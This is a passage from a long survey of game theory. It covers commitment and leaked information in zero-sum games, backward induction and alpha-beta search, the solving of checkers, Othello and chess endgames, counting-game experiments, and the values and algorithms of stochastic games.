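|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, 5 rounds | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% errors, 5 rounds | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 10% errors, 5 rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10% errors, 10 rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

"Commit" here means the action that is best for a leader whose choice is visible. Bagwell's pure equilibrium fits the first round with 10% errors fairly well, but play moved away from it as the students gained experience. Its central prediction, that followers would disregard the report, also failed. In the noisy sessions, followers saw a report of the commitment action 212 times and replied as if it were false only 16 times.

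The evidence for the mixed equilibrium of van Damme and Hurkens is weaker. In the last round of the 1% session and of the longer 10% session, the share of leaders who committed was statistically compatible with the predicted 99% and 90%. But a test on 11 leaders could miss a large deviation, and few followers saw the other report. The students may have just believed the report they saw, which would be enough for leaders to learn that they earn more by committing. Oddly, a smaller share of leaders committed at the end of the noiseless session than at the end of the 1% session. Huck and Müller think the students in the noiseless session understood the game quickly and got bored.

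### Leaked answers about the draw

In the models so far, the follower cannot control the quality of the report he gets, but a spy can often choose what to find out. *Adversarial Leakage in Games* (Alon, Emek and colleagues) studies zero-sum games in which the leader wins either 1 or 0, and the follower chooses b yes-or-no questions about the row she drew and learns the true answers. In the paper's "strong" model, he sees her probabilities before he chooses the questions.

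The damage depends on the value of the game without leaks. Suppose the leader hides in one of 100 boxes and the follower may open one. She wins unless he finds her, so the value is 0.99. Three answers let him sort the boxes into eight groups and open one box in whichever group she is in, so he finds her 8% of the time instead of 1%. In general, if the value is 1 − ε, her ordinary maximin mixture still guarantees at least

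1 − 2<sup>b</sup>ε,

and the box game shows that no better guarantee is possible for all games.

For any value q, Alon and colleagues also prove an upper limit of

q<sup>2<sup>b</sup></sup>

on what she can get, so each extra answer squares the limit. If q is 1/2, the limit is 1/4 after one answer, 1/16 after two and 1/256 after three. The proof constructs the follower's questions. Some column holds her chance of winning to at most q. Now keep only the rows that win against that column, and scale up their probabilities. Because the game has value q, some other column holds her to at most q against this new mixture too, so she beats both columns with probability at most q². After 2<sup>b</sup> columns, she beats all of them with probability at most q<sup>2<sup>b</sup></sup>. The follower uses his b answers to learn which of the columns defeats the row she drew.

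Together, the bounds give a sharp threshold when the value is close to 1. With ε = 1/1,000, five leaked answers leave the leader a winning chance of at least 0.968, while thirteen reduce it to less than 0.0003. The follower can also win with far fewer answers than it takes to identify her row. In a game with a million rows and value 1/2, five answers are enough to beat her every time, while identifying her row takes twenty. If she plays all rows equally often, her chance of winning is either 0 or at least one in a million. Five answers push it below one in a million, so it must be 0, which means the same questions and columns beat every row.

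The leader's maximin mixture can be a bad choice once there are leaks. Alon and colleagues build a game with nine rows, fourteen columns and a value of 1/2. Row 1 wins against the first seven columns and row 2 against the last seven. Mixing these two rows equally is her only maximin strategy, but she always loses with it after a single leaked answer, which reveals the row she drew. If she instead mixes the other seven rows equally, she gets 3/7 without a leak and at least 1/7 with one. She can compute her best mixture in polynomial time for a fixed number of leaked answers. If the number is part of the input, even approximating her best payoff within any factor is NP-hard.

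In the "weak" model, the follower must choose his questions first, and the leader sees them before choosing her probabilities. This often makes her much better off, because the questions sort her rows into groups and she can choose to draw only from the group with the highest value. The follower then learns nothing new from the answers. Alon and colleagues prove that some games keep almost all of their value in this model until the number of answers is close to log log m, where m is the number of rows, and that a few more answers then reduce the value to 0.

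The order of moves matters here even though the leader randomizes. This is consistent with the minimax theorem because the follower in the weak model makes a pure commitment by revealing a definite set of questions. If he could randomize over his questions and keep them secret, he could hold the leader to the same payoff as in the strong model.

*Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) considers a leader who plays matching pennies repeatedly, getting 1 or 0 each round, and uses a random source that her opponent partly sees. If the source produces fair coin tosses and a fraction α of them leaks, she can still secure an average of (1 − α)/2, even without knowing which tosses have leaked.

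### Seeing past draws

A follower may have no announcement, only a record of the leader's past play. In a zero-sum game this can't hurt a leader who plays her maximin mixture, because misjudging her probabilities can only worsen the follower's reply. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) gives a zero-sum example in which a follower with few observations sometimes replies in a way that favors the leader, and does so less often as he observes more. In the four-cell game, suppose he has seen one past draw and assumes that she always plays that row. If she plays Top with probability 5/12, she gets 49/24, or about 2.04, slightly more than the value.

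The same work also gives a non-zero-sum game in which the follower's uncertainty always hurts the leader. The software vendor's inspections show how this can happen. If she inspects 11% of the time, a customer who knows this complies. But a customer who judges by the last ten occasions has a 31% chance of having seen no inspection, in which case he cheats. The vendor loses about 3.1 on average, more than the 2 she loses in simultaneous play.

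### The temptation to go back on a commitment

All of these models assume that the leader sticks to her announced choice. After a pure commitment, she would often prefer to change it once the follower has responded. In the four-cell game, once the follower has answered Bottom with Left, the leader would gain 3 by switching to Top.

In a zero-sum game without a saddle point in pure strategies, the leader always faces this temptation. The follower's reply is already his best, so if she couldn't gain by switching either, the pair would be a saddle point. Her gain from switching is at least the gap between her payoffs from moving second and moving first, because her best reply to any column gives her at least the minimax value. Here the gap is 2 and the gain from switching is 3. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) has a simple example from security. A defender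 places a sensor, the attacker takes the uncovered route, and the defender would then like to move the sensor.

In games that aren't zero-sum, the leader's temptation to depart from its announced plan can destroy a gain that both sides know about. *Stackelberg games with the third party* (2024) studies a leading firm that announces a plan, waits for the others to respond, and then does better by quietly departing from it. The paper proposes a third party that punishes departures heavily enough to make keeping the plan worthwhile.

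The remedy works less well if outsiders don't know how strong a reason the leader has to keep her word. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) considers a borrower who offers an interest rate and can later default, in which case a court takes her assets. For example, a borrower with assets of 0.75 can credibly offer 50% interest, and one with assets of 0.56 can credibly offer 40%. If lenders can't tell them apart, both offer 40%. Li proves that, under a standard restriction on what lenders infer from unexpected offers, every borrower does only as well as the least trustworthy type would if lenders knew her type.

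A mixed commitment in a zero-sum game doesn't need enforcement in the same way, but whether the leader has reason to keep it depends on how the follower replies. If she commits to playing Top a third of the time, always playing Left is a best response for him, but it gives her a reason to play Top every time. He might not notice for a while, since a single Top is consistent with her promise.

The follower can remove the leader's temptation to break her word by playing his equilibrium mixture, half Left and half Right. He loses nothing if she keeps her word, because both columns are best responses to her announced mixture, so a follower who doubts the announcement should play it. The leader still gets 2. With 10% errors in his report, he has to mix for the same reason, choosing "always Left" with probability 4/19 and the reverse plan with probability 15/19. If he always replied Left, she would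 switch to Top, and if he always used the reverse plan, she would stop playing Top.

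## Backward induction in long games with open information

In chess the players take turns, and each sees every move the other makes, which game theorists call perfect information. Each move is a commitment, because the player can't take it back and the opponent sees it before replying, so the players alternate as leader and follower. The method that solves a game with one commitment and one reply also solves these longer games, provided that nothing in them depends on chance.

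In a three-move game, one player moves first and third and wants the final number to be high, while the other moves second and wants it to be low.

```
                        She
                  /             \
                 A               B
                /                 \
              He                   He
            /    \               /    \
           C      D             E      F
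          /        \           /        \
        She        She       She        She
        / \        / \       / \        / \
       3   5      6   9     1   2      0   7
```

Backward induction fills in the tree from the bottom:

1. On the third move she takes the larger number, so the four lowest positions are worth 5, 9, 2 and 7 to her.
2. On the second move he picks the position that is worth less to her. After A he plays C, which costs him 5 instead of 9. After B he plays E, which costs him 2 instead of 7.
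3. On the first move she compares 5 with 2 and plays A.

With best play the game goes A, C and ends with 5. Its value is a maximum of minimums of maximums, and a longer game adds more layers. Backward induction makes one comparison at each position where a player moves, so it needs seven for this tree. The same game written as a matrix has 128 cells, because she has 32 plans (two opening moves, and two choices in each of four later positions) and he has four.

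### Every finite game of this kind has a value

Neither player needs to randomize in such a game. There is a number v such that she has a pure strategy that brings her at least v whatever he does, and he has a pure strategy that holds her to at most v whatever she does. The proof is by induction on the length of the longest possible play.

- If no moves remain, the game is over and v is the payoff.
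- Suppose the claim holds for all games of at most n − 1 moves, and take a game of at most n. Each opening move k leads to a shorter game, which has a value v<sub>k</sub> by assumption.
- If she makes the opening move, let v be the largest v<sub>k</sub>. She can guarantee v by choosing that move and then playing her safe strategy for the rest. He can hold her to v by waiting for her move and then playing his safe strategy for the game it leads to, because no v<sub>k</sub> is larger than v.
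- If he makes the opening move, v is the smallest v<sub>k</sub>, and the same argument works with the roles swapped.

In the simultaneous game with rows (4, 0) and (1, 3), a player could publish her probabilities but had to hide the result of the random draw. With open information, she can show her opponent her whole plan before the first move and still secure v.

In a game that ends in a win, a draw or a loss, v can take only three values. Hamkins (2025) uses this in *The fundamental theorem of finite games* to distinguish two meanings of the claim that chess is a draw. It might mean only that neither player can force a win, or it might mean that each player has a strategy that never loses. In a finite game, the first implies the second. If neither player can force a win, v must be a draw, and the two safe strategies then guarantee each player at least a draw.

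Ewerhart points out in *Backward Induction and the Game-Theoretic Analysis of Chess* that chess was strictly an infinite game under the rules of the time, so backward induction didn't directly apply. A player had to claim a draw by repetition, and if nobody did, the game could go on forever. Since 2014 the international rules have ended the game automatically after a fivefold repetition, or after 75 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The theorem still holds for the infinite version, and Ewerhart shows how to derive it from the finite one.

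### Branches that cannot matter

She can often find the exact value without reading the whole tree. Suppose she reads the end points above from left to right.

1. After A and C she finds 3 and 5, so C is worth 5.
2. After A and D she finds 6. He would never go there, since D now costs him at least 6 and C costs him 5. She skips the 9 and concludes that A is worth 5.
3. After B and E she finds 1 and 2. He can therefore hold her to 2 after B, and she already has 5 from A. She skips F and both of its end points.

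She has read five of the eight numbers. Programmers call this procedure alpha-beta search, after the two bounds it tracks, which are what each player has already secured elsewhere. It always gives the same result as full backward induction.

She also could not have proved that the value is 5 by reading fewer than these five numbers. The proof needs a plan for her that never yields less than 5 and a plan for him that never yields more than 5. Her plan is to play A, then take the 5 after C or the 6 after D. The 9 would be better than the 6, but the proof doesn't need it. His plan is to answer A with C and B with E, which leads to 3, 5, 1 or 2. Together, the two plans can reach exactly the five end points she read.

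A plan fixes one player's choices but must cover all of the opponent's, so it branches only at every second move. If each position offers b moves and the game lasts d moves, the full tree has about b<sup>d</sup> end points, but the two plans need only about b<sup>d/2</sup>. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gives a simplified example with eight choices at each of 47 moves, where pruning could cut the tree from about 10<sup>42</sup> positions to about 10<sup>21</sup>.

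The full saving requires looking at the best move first. If she had started with B in the small tree, she would have read seven numbers instead of five, because B's low value would not have let her skip any of the numbers after A. Programs therefore use a quick formula that scores positions to guess which moves are good. A wrong guess slows the search but doesn't change the answer.

### What Zermelo proved

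Many textbooks say that Ernst Zermelo solved chess in principle by backward induction in 1913. In *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated his paper and found no backward induction in it. They suspect the story spread partly because there was no English version to check.

Zermelo wanted to define a winning position without appealing to vague notions such as a "perfect player". He looked forward from the position at its possible continuations. White can force a win within r moves exactly when there is a non-empty set of continuations that all end in a win for White within r moves. Wherever Black could have moved differently, the set must also contain a continuation that starts the same way and then includes that other move. In modern terms, the set lists everything that can happen when White follows a winning strategy. If no such set exists, White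 may still have a set of continuations that puts off defeat forever, which counts as a draw because Zermelo's version of chess has no stopping rule. If White has neither kind of set, Black can force a win.

Zermelo was more interested in how long a win takes, and claimed that it never takes more moves than there are positions. He argued that otherwise some position would occur twice, and White could have won sooner by playing the first time as she did the second. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes König noticed a gap in this argument, since Black might not play the same way both times. Zermelo supplied a new proof. Soon afterward László Kalmár showed that the original idea could work, even with infinitely many positions, and that a player who can win can do so without any position occurring twice.

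Schwalbe and Walker write that the first proof by backward induction seems to be in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, and that Harold Kuhn first connected Zermelo with induction in 1953. They also correct a history of game theory that credits Zermelo with showing that the first mover cannot lose. His argument does not rule out that White is lost from the start. Zermelo thought that chess would lose its character as a game if there were a definite answer for the starting position.

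Kalmár's proof did contain something close to the method that computers now use. He described the positions from which a player can win as the smallest set that obeys two rules:

- If it is her move and some move leads into the set, the position is in the set.
- If it is his move and every move leads into the set, the position is in the set.

A computer can build this set by starting with all checkmates and applying the rules until they add no new positions. It then does the same for the other player. Any position in neither set is a draw. Chess programmers call this retrograde analysis. The method needs no limit on the length of the game, because positions where play would repeat forever never enter either set.

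### How far computers have got

Researchers distinguish three levels of solving a game. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play but no way to achieve it. In Hex, for example, the first player can win, but on large boards nobody knows how. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

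Connect Four has been strongly solved. The tables in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) show that, on the standard board, opening in the middle column wins, while two of the other six opening moves draw and four lose. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of games and machine learning, lists Nine Men's Morris, the African sowing game Awari and checkers among the solved games.

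Checkers was a much larger problem, with about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions. Schaeffer and colleagues started in 1989 and proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. They used retrograde analysis to compute the exact result for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, so a search from the starting position only had to reach one of those positions. Games reach them quickly because players must capture when they can.

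| Method | Estimated size for checkers |
|---|---|
| Tables for every position | 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> entries |
| Alpha-beta search alone, with perfect move ordering | 10<sup>21</sup> positions |
| Tables up to ten pieces plus a search | 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> entries and about 10<sup>14</sup> search steps |

Pruning cut the opening of checkers from about 300 possible three-move sequences to 19 that had to be solved. Black moves first and has seven possible moves. One of them takes a piece from square 9 to square 13, and White has seven replies. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that one reply leads to a draw and that the other six give Black at least a draw, so the value of Black's move is a draw. For Black's other six moves, they only had to show that Black can't win, and a single good reply by White was enough in each case. They did not determine whether some of those moves lose.

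Othello is larger still, with about 10<sup>28</sup> positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that it is a draw too. An existing program first estimated the value of nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares. From these, Takizawa selected 2,587 whose estimates, if correct, would prove the draw. Checking them required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and the program searched 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> positions in all, or one for every seven billion in the game. All 2,587 estimates were correct. Much of the computing time went into positions where one side was clearly ahead. These couldn't be skipped, because a proof has to refute bad moves as well as good ones.

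Chess has somewhere between 10<sup>40</sup> and 10<sup>50</sup> positions, and no one has worked back from the endgame to anywhere near the first move. Complete tables of solved positions stop at seven pieces, counting the kings. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, they cover 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes, about a third of a bit per position. In one of these positions, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture.

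There are 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> positions with eight pieces, almost a hundred times as many as with seven. A capture leads to a seven-piece ending, but a promotion leads to another eight-piece ending with one pawn fewer, so a program has to solve the endings without pawns first, then those with one pawn, and so on. Lichess' *Op1*, a February 2026 post on the free chess site, describes a way to avoid this sequence. Its tables cover only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path on the same file. Neither can promote until something is captured, so every move leads either to a seven-piece ending or to another position of the same type. These positions are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but they make up about half of those that players actually reach. The tables take up 63 tebibytes.

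In May 2026 Ronald de Man, who wrote the program behind the seven-piece tables, announced one that can build any eight-piece table on ordinary hardware. He reported in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, posted under the name syzygy, that building the table for four knights against two rooks took five hours and 40 minutes. That table is about 48 times smaller than the largest ones, because swapping identical pieces doesn't change the position. A full set would have 2,520 tables and fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes. He doesn't expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030, and thinks the main obstacle is finding someone to host the files.

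### When the opponent makes an unexpected move

Backward induction predicts each player's move by assuming that everyone will play well afterward. This assumption is controversial outside zero-sum games. The usual example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or pass. Here is a four-turn version, with her payoff listed first.

| If the game stops at | Payoffs |
|---|---|
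| Turn 1 (hers) | 4, 1 |
| Turn 2 (his) | 2, 8 |
| Turn 3 (hers) | 16, 4 |
| Turn 4 (his) | 8, 32 |
| Nobody stops | 64, 16 |

At turn 4 he stops, since 32 is more than 16. At turn 3 she therefore prefers 16 to 8 and stops. At turn 2 he prefers 8 to 4 and stops, and at turn 1 she prefers 4 to 2 and stops. She gets 4 and he gets 1, although both would get more if they passed three times.

In 1995 Robert Aumann based this reasoning on common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both players are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on without end. He defined a rational player as one who, at each of her turns, including those that play won't reach, never chooses a plan if she knows that another would bring her more from there on. At turn 4, his rationality is enough to make him stop. At turn 3, she stops because she also knows that he is rational. Each earlier turn requires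 one more layer of knowledge, and common knowledge includes every layer. Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction result in every finite game with perfect information and no tied payoffs.

Ken Binmore, Philip Reny and others had objected to this kind of reasoning. He moves at turn 2 only if she passed at turn 1. If it had been common knowledge that she was rational, she would have stopped. So when he chooses, the assumption that was supposed to guide him is false. He might conclude that she is the kind of player who passes, and pass too in the hope of getting 32 at turn 4. If she foresees this, she has a good reason to pass at turn 1, because she can then stop at turn 3 and take 16.

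Aumann's theorem is correct, since it covers only situations in which common knowledge holds, and in those nobody passes. The dispute is about what "if he were to reach turn 2" means. Joseph Halpern showed in 2001 that Aumann and Robert Stalnaker, who had reached opposite conclusions, interpret it differently. When Aumann imagines a surprising move, he keeps the players' later plans fixed, while Stalnaker lets players revise their beliefs about each other's plans. Stalnaker's reading seems closer to what people do when someone surprises them.

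In a zero-sum game, she can play safely without settling this question. Her backward induction strategy guarantees her at least v against any opponent, rational or not. An unexpected move can't hurt her, because the value of a position where he moves is the smallest value among the positions he can move to. Whichever move he picks, the new position is worth at least as much to her as the old one. In the three-move tree, she expects him to answer A with C, and if he plays D instead, she gets 9 rather than 5.

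By following this strategy, she may miss a larger gain against a weak opponent. If she knows that he would answer B with F, she should play B and get 7, but backward induction selects A, which gives her 5. Ellsberg made the same complaint about safe play in simultaneous games. The problem matters more when many moves have the same value, as they do in a game with only three results. Backward induction treats all drawing moves as equal, although some are much harder to answer than others. In Connect Four, even the six opening moves that don't win can work against a poor player. Of the opponent's 42 possible first replies to them, 20 give the first player a winning position.

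A weak solution may also fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. The checkers proof doesn't always show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake, because proving a draw doesn't require that information. Takizawa's Othello program never loses, but it may not take advantage of a blunder. Takizawa proposes the name "semi-strong" for a solution between weak and strong that always finds the best move.

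### Two rounds of elimination

*Chess-like games are dominance solvable in at most two steps* (Ewerhart, 2000) shows that a finite zero-sum game with open information and three possible results can be solved by removing dominated strategies in at most two steps. Even a long game of this kind therefore doesn't need a long chain of assumptions about the opponent. A strategy is dominated if another one does at least as well against everything the opponent might do and better against at least one of those things.

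The idea can be explained for a game whose value is a draw.

1. A plan that reaches a won position but doesn't always win from there is dominated by a plan that plays the same way elsewhere and does win from there. The first round removes such plans for both players.
2. A plan that sometimes moves into a lost position can survive the first round, because the move may be a trap that beats a careless opponent. But the first round has removed the careless opponents. The move now always loses, so the second round removes the plan in favor of one that avoids the move and keeps at least a draw.

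The remaining plans never lose to one another, so every game between them is a draw. If one player can force a win from the start, the first round of elimination is enough. Since no result is better than a win, any plan that always wins dominates any plan that doesn't. Ewerhart later proved that a game with n possible results needs at most n − 1 rounds, however long the game lasts.

The two rounds still require her to believe that her opponent will never fail to win a won position, which is a strong assumption about a human. Lichess gives an example from 1976, when Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi, two of the strongest players of their time, reached an eight-piece ending. The tables show that White was winning, but the game was drawn. A player who sets a trap in a lost position is therefore not irrational, even though the second round would eliminate her plan.

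### Counting games in the laboratory

Experiments on backward induction long relied on the centipede game, in which people usually pass. That result is hard to interpret because a player who passes may have failed to reason backward, may have reasoned correctly but expect her opponent to pass, or may want both players to earn more. A zero-sum game removes the last two explanations. One of the simplest is a counting game, in which two players take turns adding a number to a running total and whoever reaches the target wins.

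In one simple game, two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a total that starts at 0, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 18 can always win, because the opponent can only make it 19 or 20. By the same reasoning, a player who reaches 15 can always get to 18, and the same holds for 12, 9, 6 and 3. The first player can't reach 3 in one move, so the second player can always win. Each of the games below has a similar sequence of winning totals.

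| Target | Each player adds | Winning totals | Winner with best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 or 2 | 3, 6, 9, …, 21 | Second player |
| 15 | 1 to 3 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | First player |
| 100 | 1 to 9 | 10, 20, 30, …, 100 | Second player |
| 100 | 1 to 10 | 1, 12, 23, …, 100 | First player |

A player who has reached one of these totals can win whatever the opponent does, so her beliefs about the opponent's rationality don't matter. If she makes a mistake from there, it can only be because she failed to find the winning strategy.

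In *Epiphany in the Game of 21* (2010), Martin Dufwenberg, Ramya Sundaram and David Butler had subjects play the game to 21 and a shorter version with a target of 6, varying which came first. Those who began with the short game did better at the long one. This fits backward induction well, since the short game is the last part of the long one and has a ladder of only two steps.

In *Experience and Insight in the Race Game* (2010), Uri Gneezy, Aldo Rustichini and Alexander Vostroknutov had people play the game repeatedly, including the version with a target of 15. Players first stopped making mistakes near the target and only later learned the earlier winning totals. They learned to work backward one step at a time, with practice, rather than solving the whole game before the first move.

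Levitt, List and Sadoff compared the two kinds of game in *Checkmate*, with world-class chess players as subjects. In the centipede game, the players almost never stopped at the first turn and behaved much like students. In contrast, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had reported in 2009 that 69% of highly ranked chess players stopped at the first turn, as did every grandmaster. Many of the players in *Checkmate* did find the backward induction strategy in the two counting games with a target of 100. Players' choices in the centipede game had no systematic relationship to their performance in the counting games.

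The most useful of these results is that the study found no relationship between passing in the centipede game and performance at counting to 100. If people passed because they could not reason backward, they should also have done badly at counting to 100. This suggests that the centipede game mainly measures what people expect of each other. The disagreement with the 2009 experiment is consistent with this, since a player who passes expects the opponent to pass too, and that expectation may vary between tournaments.

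Even in a counting game, people may reason backward only from the nearest goal. Marco Mantovani had subjects play a series of such games and then added a smaller prize for reaching an earlier total. Most players at first worked back from the smaller prize and ignored the larger one until later in the game. Only a small fraction considered both prizes from the start.

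## Chance, simultaneous moves and hidden information

Backward induction works in chess because the player to move always knows the exact position. It still works with dice or simultaneous moves, as long as both players know where the game stands at the start of each stage. It stops working when a card is hidden, because the value of a position then depends on how the players reached it.

### Shapley's recursion

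In 1953 Lloyd Shapley described stochastic games, which move between states that each have their own payoff matrix. Both players know the current state, and they move at the same time, one choosing a row and the other a column. Their choices, sometimes combined with chance, determine the next state.

Here is one with two states. State A is the four-cell game with a future attached to the bottom row.

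| State A | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, then the game ends | 0, then the game ends |
| Bottom | 1, then B with probability 1/2 | 3, then B with probability 1/2 |

State B has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). Whatever the players do there, the game then returns to A with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends.

The game can last any number of stages, so there is no last move to start from. Shapley's method instead treats the game as if only one stage remained, then two, and so on.

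1. With one stage left, the future is worth nothing. A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, the values of the two matrices.
2. With two stages left, reaching B is worth 1. A half chance of that adds 0.5 to the bottom row of A, whose rows become (4, 0) and (1.5, 3.5), with a value of 7/3. A half chance of returning to A, worth 2, adds 1 to every cell of B, which makes B worth 2.

The last two columns of the table show what the row player gets if she must commit to a visible row in every stage.

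| Stages left | A, simultaneous | B, simultaneous | A, she commits to a row | B, she commits to a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7/3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 8/3 | 13/6 | 5/4 | 1/2 |
| No limit | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

In general, let r(s, a, b) be her payoff in state s when she plays row a and he plays column b, let γ be the probability that the game continues, and let p(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that it then moves to s′. The values satisfy

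v(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ],

where val is the value of the matrix inside the brackets, with mixed strategies allowed.

Repeating the calculation leads to the same values from any starting guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, their matrices differ by at most γd in any cell, and so do the values of those matrices. Each round therefore shrinks the bound on the difference by a factor of γ, so only one set of values can satisfy the equation.

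The players don't need to remember how they got to a state. In A, she plays Top a third of the time at every stage, as in the original game. He plays Left half the time when one stage remains, but 70% of the time when there is no limit. Future play makes Bottom more attractive to her, so he has to play Left more often to keep her indifferent between Top and Bottom. A strategy that depends only on the current state is called stationary.

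### Leading in every state

If she commits first in each state, a maximum over a minimum replaces val:

v(s) = max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y allowed after x in s</sub> [ r(s, x, y) + γ Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s′ | s, x, y) v(s′) ].

In the example, this gives her 4/3 in state A, compared with 2.8 in simultaneous play. If he commits to a column first in each state, she gets 4.

*Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald, 2022) studies this recursion with coupling constraints, which let the leader's move in a state limit the follower's replies there. It defines a recursive Stackelberg equilibrium as a pair of stationary strategies that is a Stackelberg equilibrium in every state, where the value of each future state is the one the pair itself produces. An ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium only has to be best from the starting point, but the recursive kind must also be best in states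 that play never reaches, as subgame perfection requires. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning researchers know this requirement as Bellman's principle of optimality.

Such an equilibrium exists if payoffs and constraints are continuous, payoffs are bounded, the sets of choices are compact, and the follower always has some allowed reply. The payoffs need not have the convex shape that simultaneous play without randomness requires. All recursive Stackelberg equilibria of a game give the leader the same value in each state, and repeated calculation finds it. To come within ε, it takes about

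(1/(1 − γ)) · log( r<sub>max</sub> / (ε(1 − γ)) )

rounds, where r<sub>max</sub> is the largest payoff. With payoffs up to 4 and ε = 0.01, that is 14 rounds if the game continues half the time and about 1,060 if it continues 99% of the time. Each round can be expensive, however. Finding the best commitment in one state is NP-hard for arbitrary continuous payoffs, so the whole method is fast only when the one-state problems are easy.

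The result depends on the players having opposed interests. Goktas and colleagues note that Vorobeychik and Singh found general-sum games in which no stationary Stackelberg equilibrium exists. A leader in such a game may want to reward or punish the follower for his earlier moves, and a strategy that depends only on the current state can't do that. In a zero-sum game she has nothing to reward, since whatever helped him hurt her.

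One application of the model is a market that reopens repeatedly, where buyers can save part of their budget for later. An auctioneer leads by setting prices in each period, and the recursive equilibrium gives the market's prices, purchases and savings.

### When only the long run counts

The recursion requires later payoffs to count for less than earlier ones. If the players care only about the average payoff over an endless game, stationary strategies can fail completely, even though both players always know the state.

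The standard example is the Big Match, which David Gillette introduced in 1957. Each day one player writes down heads or tails and the other predicts which. The predictor gets 1 if right and 0 if wrong. But the first time the predictor says tails, that day's payoff repeats every day afterward.

- If she never predicts tails, he always writes tails and she gets 0.
- If she predicts tails with some fixed probability each day, he always writes heads. Sooner or later she predicts tails, is wrong, and gets 0 forever.

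So no stationary strategy guarantees her anything. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that she can still secure an average payoff as close to 1/2 as she likes by adjusting her probability of predicting tails in response to his past choices. With any discount factor γ below 1, Shapley's equation gives a value of exactly 1/2, and she can secure it with a stationary strategy that predicts tails with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). This is about 1% when γ is 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the probability goes to 0, and her strategy approaches never predicting tails, which guarantees her nothing.

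*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) relies on a 1981 theorem that the value of the long-run game is always the limit of the discounted values. Backward induction therefore finds the value of such a game, but may not find a strategy for playing it.

### What it costs to solve these games

In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one player or to chance, as in backgammon, where both players see the dice. The value of each state is a maximum, a minimum or an average, and neither player needs to randomize. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, proved that a fast algorithm for games about reaching a target would also give one for games about long-run averages, and vice versa.

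A strategy for the maximizing player proves a lower bound on the game's value, and a computer can easily check the proof by solving the one-player problem that her opponent then faces. A strategy for the opponent proves an upper bound in the same way. Problems with short proofs on both sides often turn out to have fast algorithms, but for decades nobody found one for turn-based stochastic games. *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*, by Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues, reports that every deterministic algorithm known at the time took exponential time in the worst case.

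This changed on October 5, 2026, when OpenAI published a deterministic algorithm for turn-based games with long-run averages in its *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). If the game's description is L bits long, the running time is about 2 raised to a constant times (log L)², which is called quasipolynomial growth. For L = 1,000, (log L)² is about 100, whereas an exponential algorithm might have 1,000 in the exponent.

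In late November, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) proved in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* that games with k chance states can be solved in about N<sup>O(2<sup>k</sup>)</sup> operations, however large the payoffs are. Here N measures the size of the network of states and moves. The case k = 0 gives a polynomial-time algorithm for games without chance, which settles the old question of whether one exists.

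The algorithm removes chance states one at a time:

1. Replace a chance state with an end point that pays an unknown amount x.
2. For any trial x, solve the remaining game and compute what the chance state would be worth, given the values of the states it leads to. If that is more than x, the trial was too low, and if it is less, the trial was too high. Exactly one x is right.
3. To find that x exactly, run the solver for the smaller game with x left as a symbol. Whenever the solver has to compare two expressions that contain x, find the x at which they are equal and use step 2 to test whether the true x lies above or below it.

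If solving the smaller game takes T operations, it involves at most T comparisons, and each can take another T operations. Each chance state therefore roughly squares the running time, which doubles the exponent, so ten chance states multiply the exponent by about a thousand. Asadi and Chatterjee note that finding a polynomial-time algorithm for any number of chance states remains an open problem.

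People have long solved these games by strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves a strategy wherever a better move is available. It is fast on typical games but slow in the worst case. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) helps to explain this speed by showing that, for games without chance, a variant runs in expected polynomial time after small random changes to the game.

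Players who don't know the transition probabilities have to estimate them. *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity* gives a method for turn-based games that needs about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for each move in each state, and no method can do much better. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 samples per move, ignoring constants and logarithms.

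Simultaneous moves make exact answers harder. A matrix game with whole-number payoffs has a rational value, but a stochastic game need not. Take a single state with these entries:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, then play again with probability 1/2 | 1, then the game ends |
| Bottom | 1, then the game ends | 0, then the game ends |

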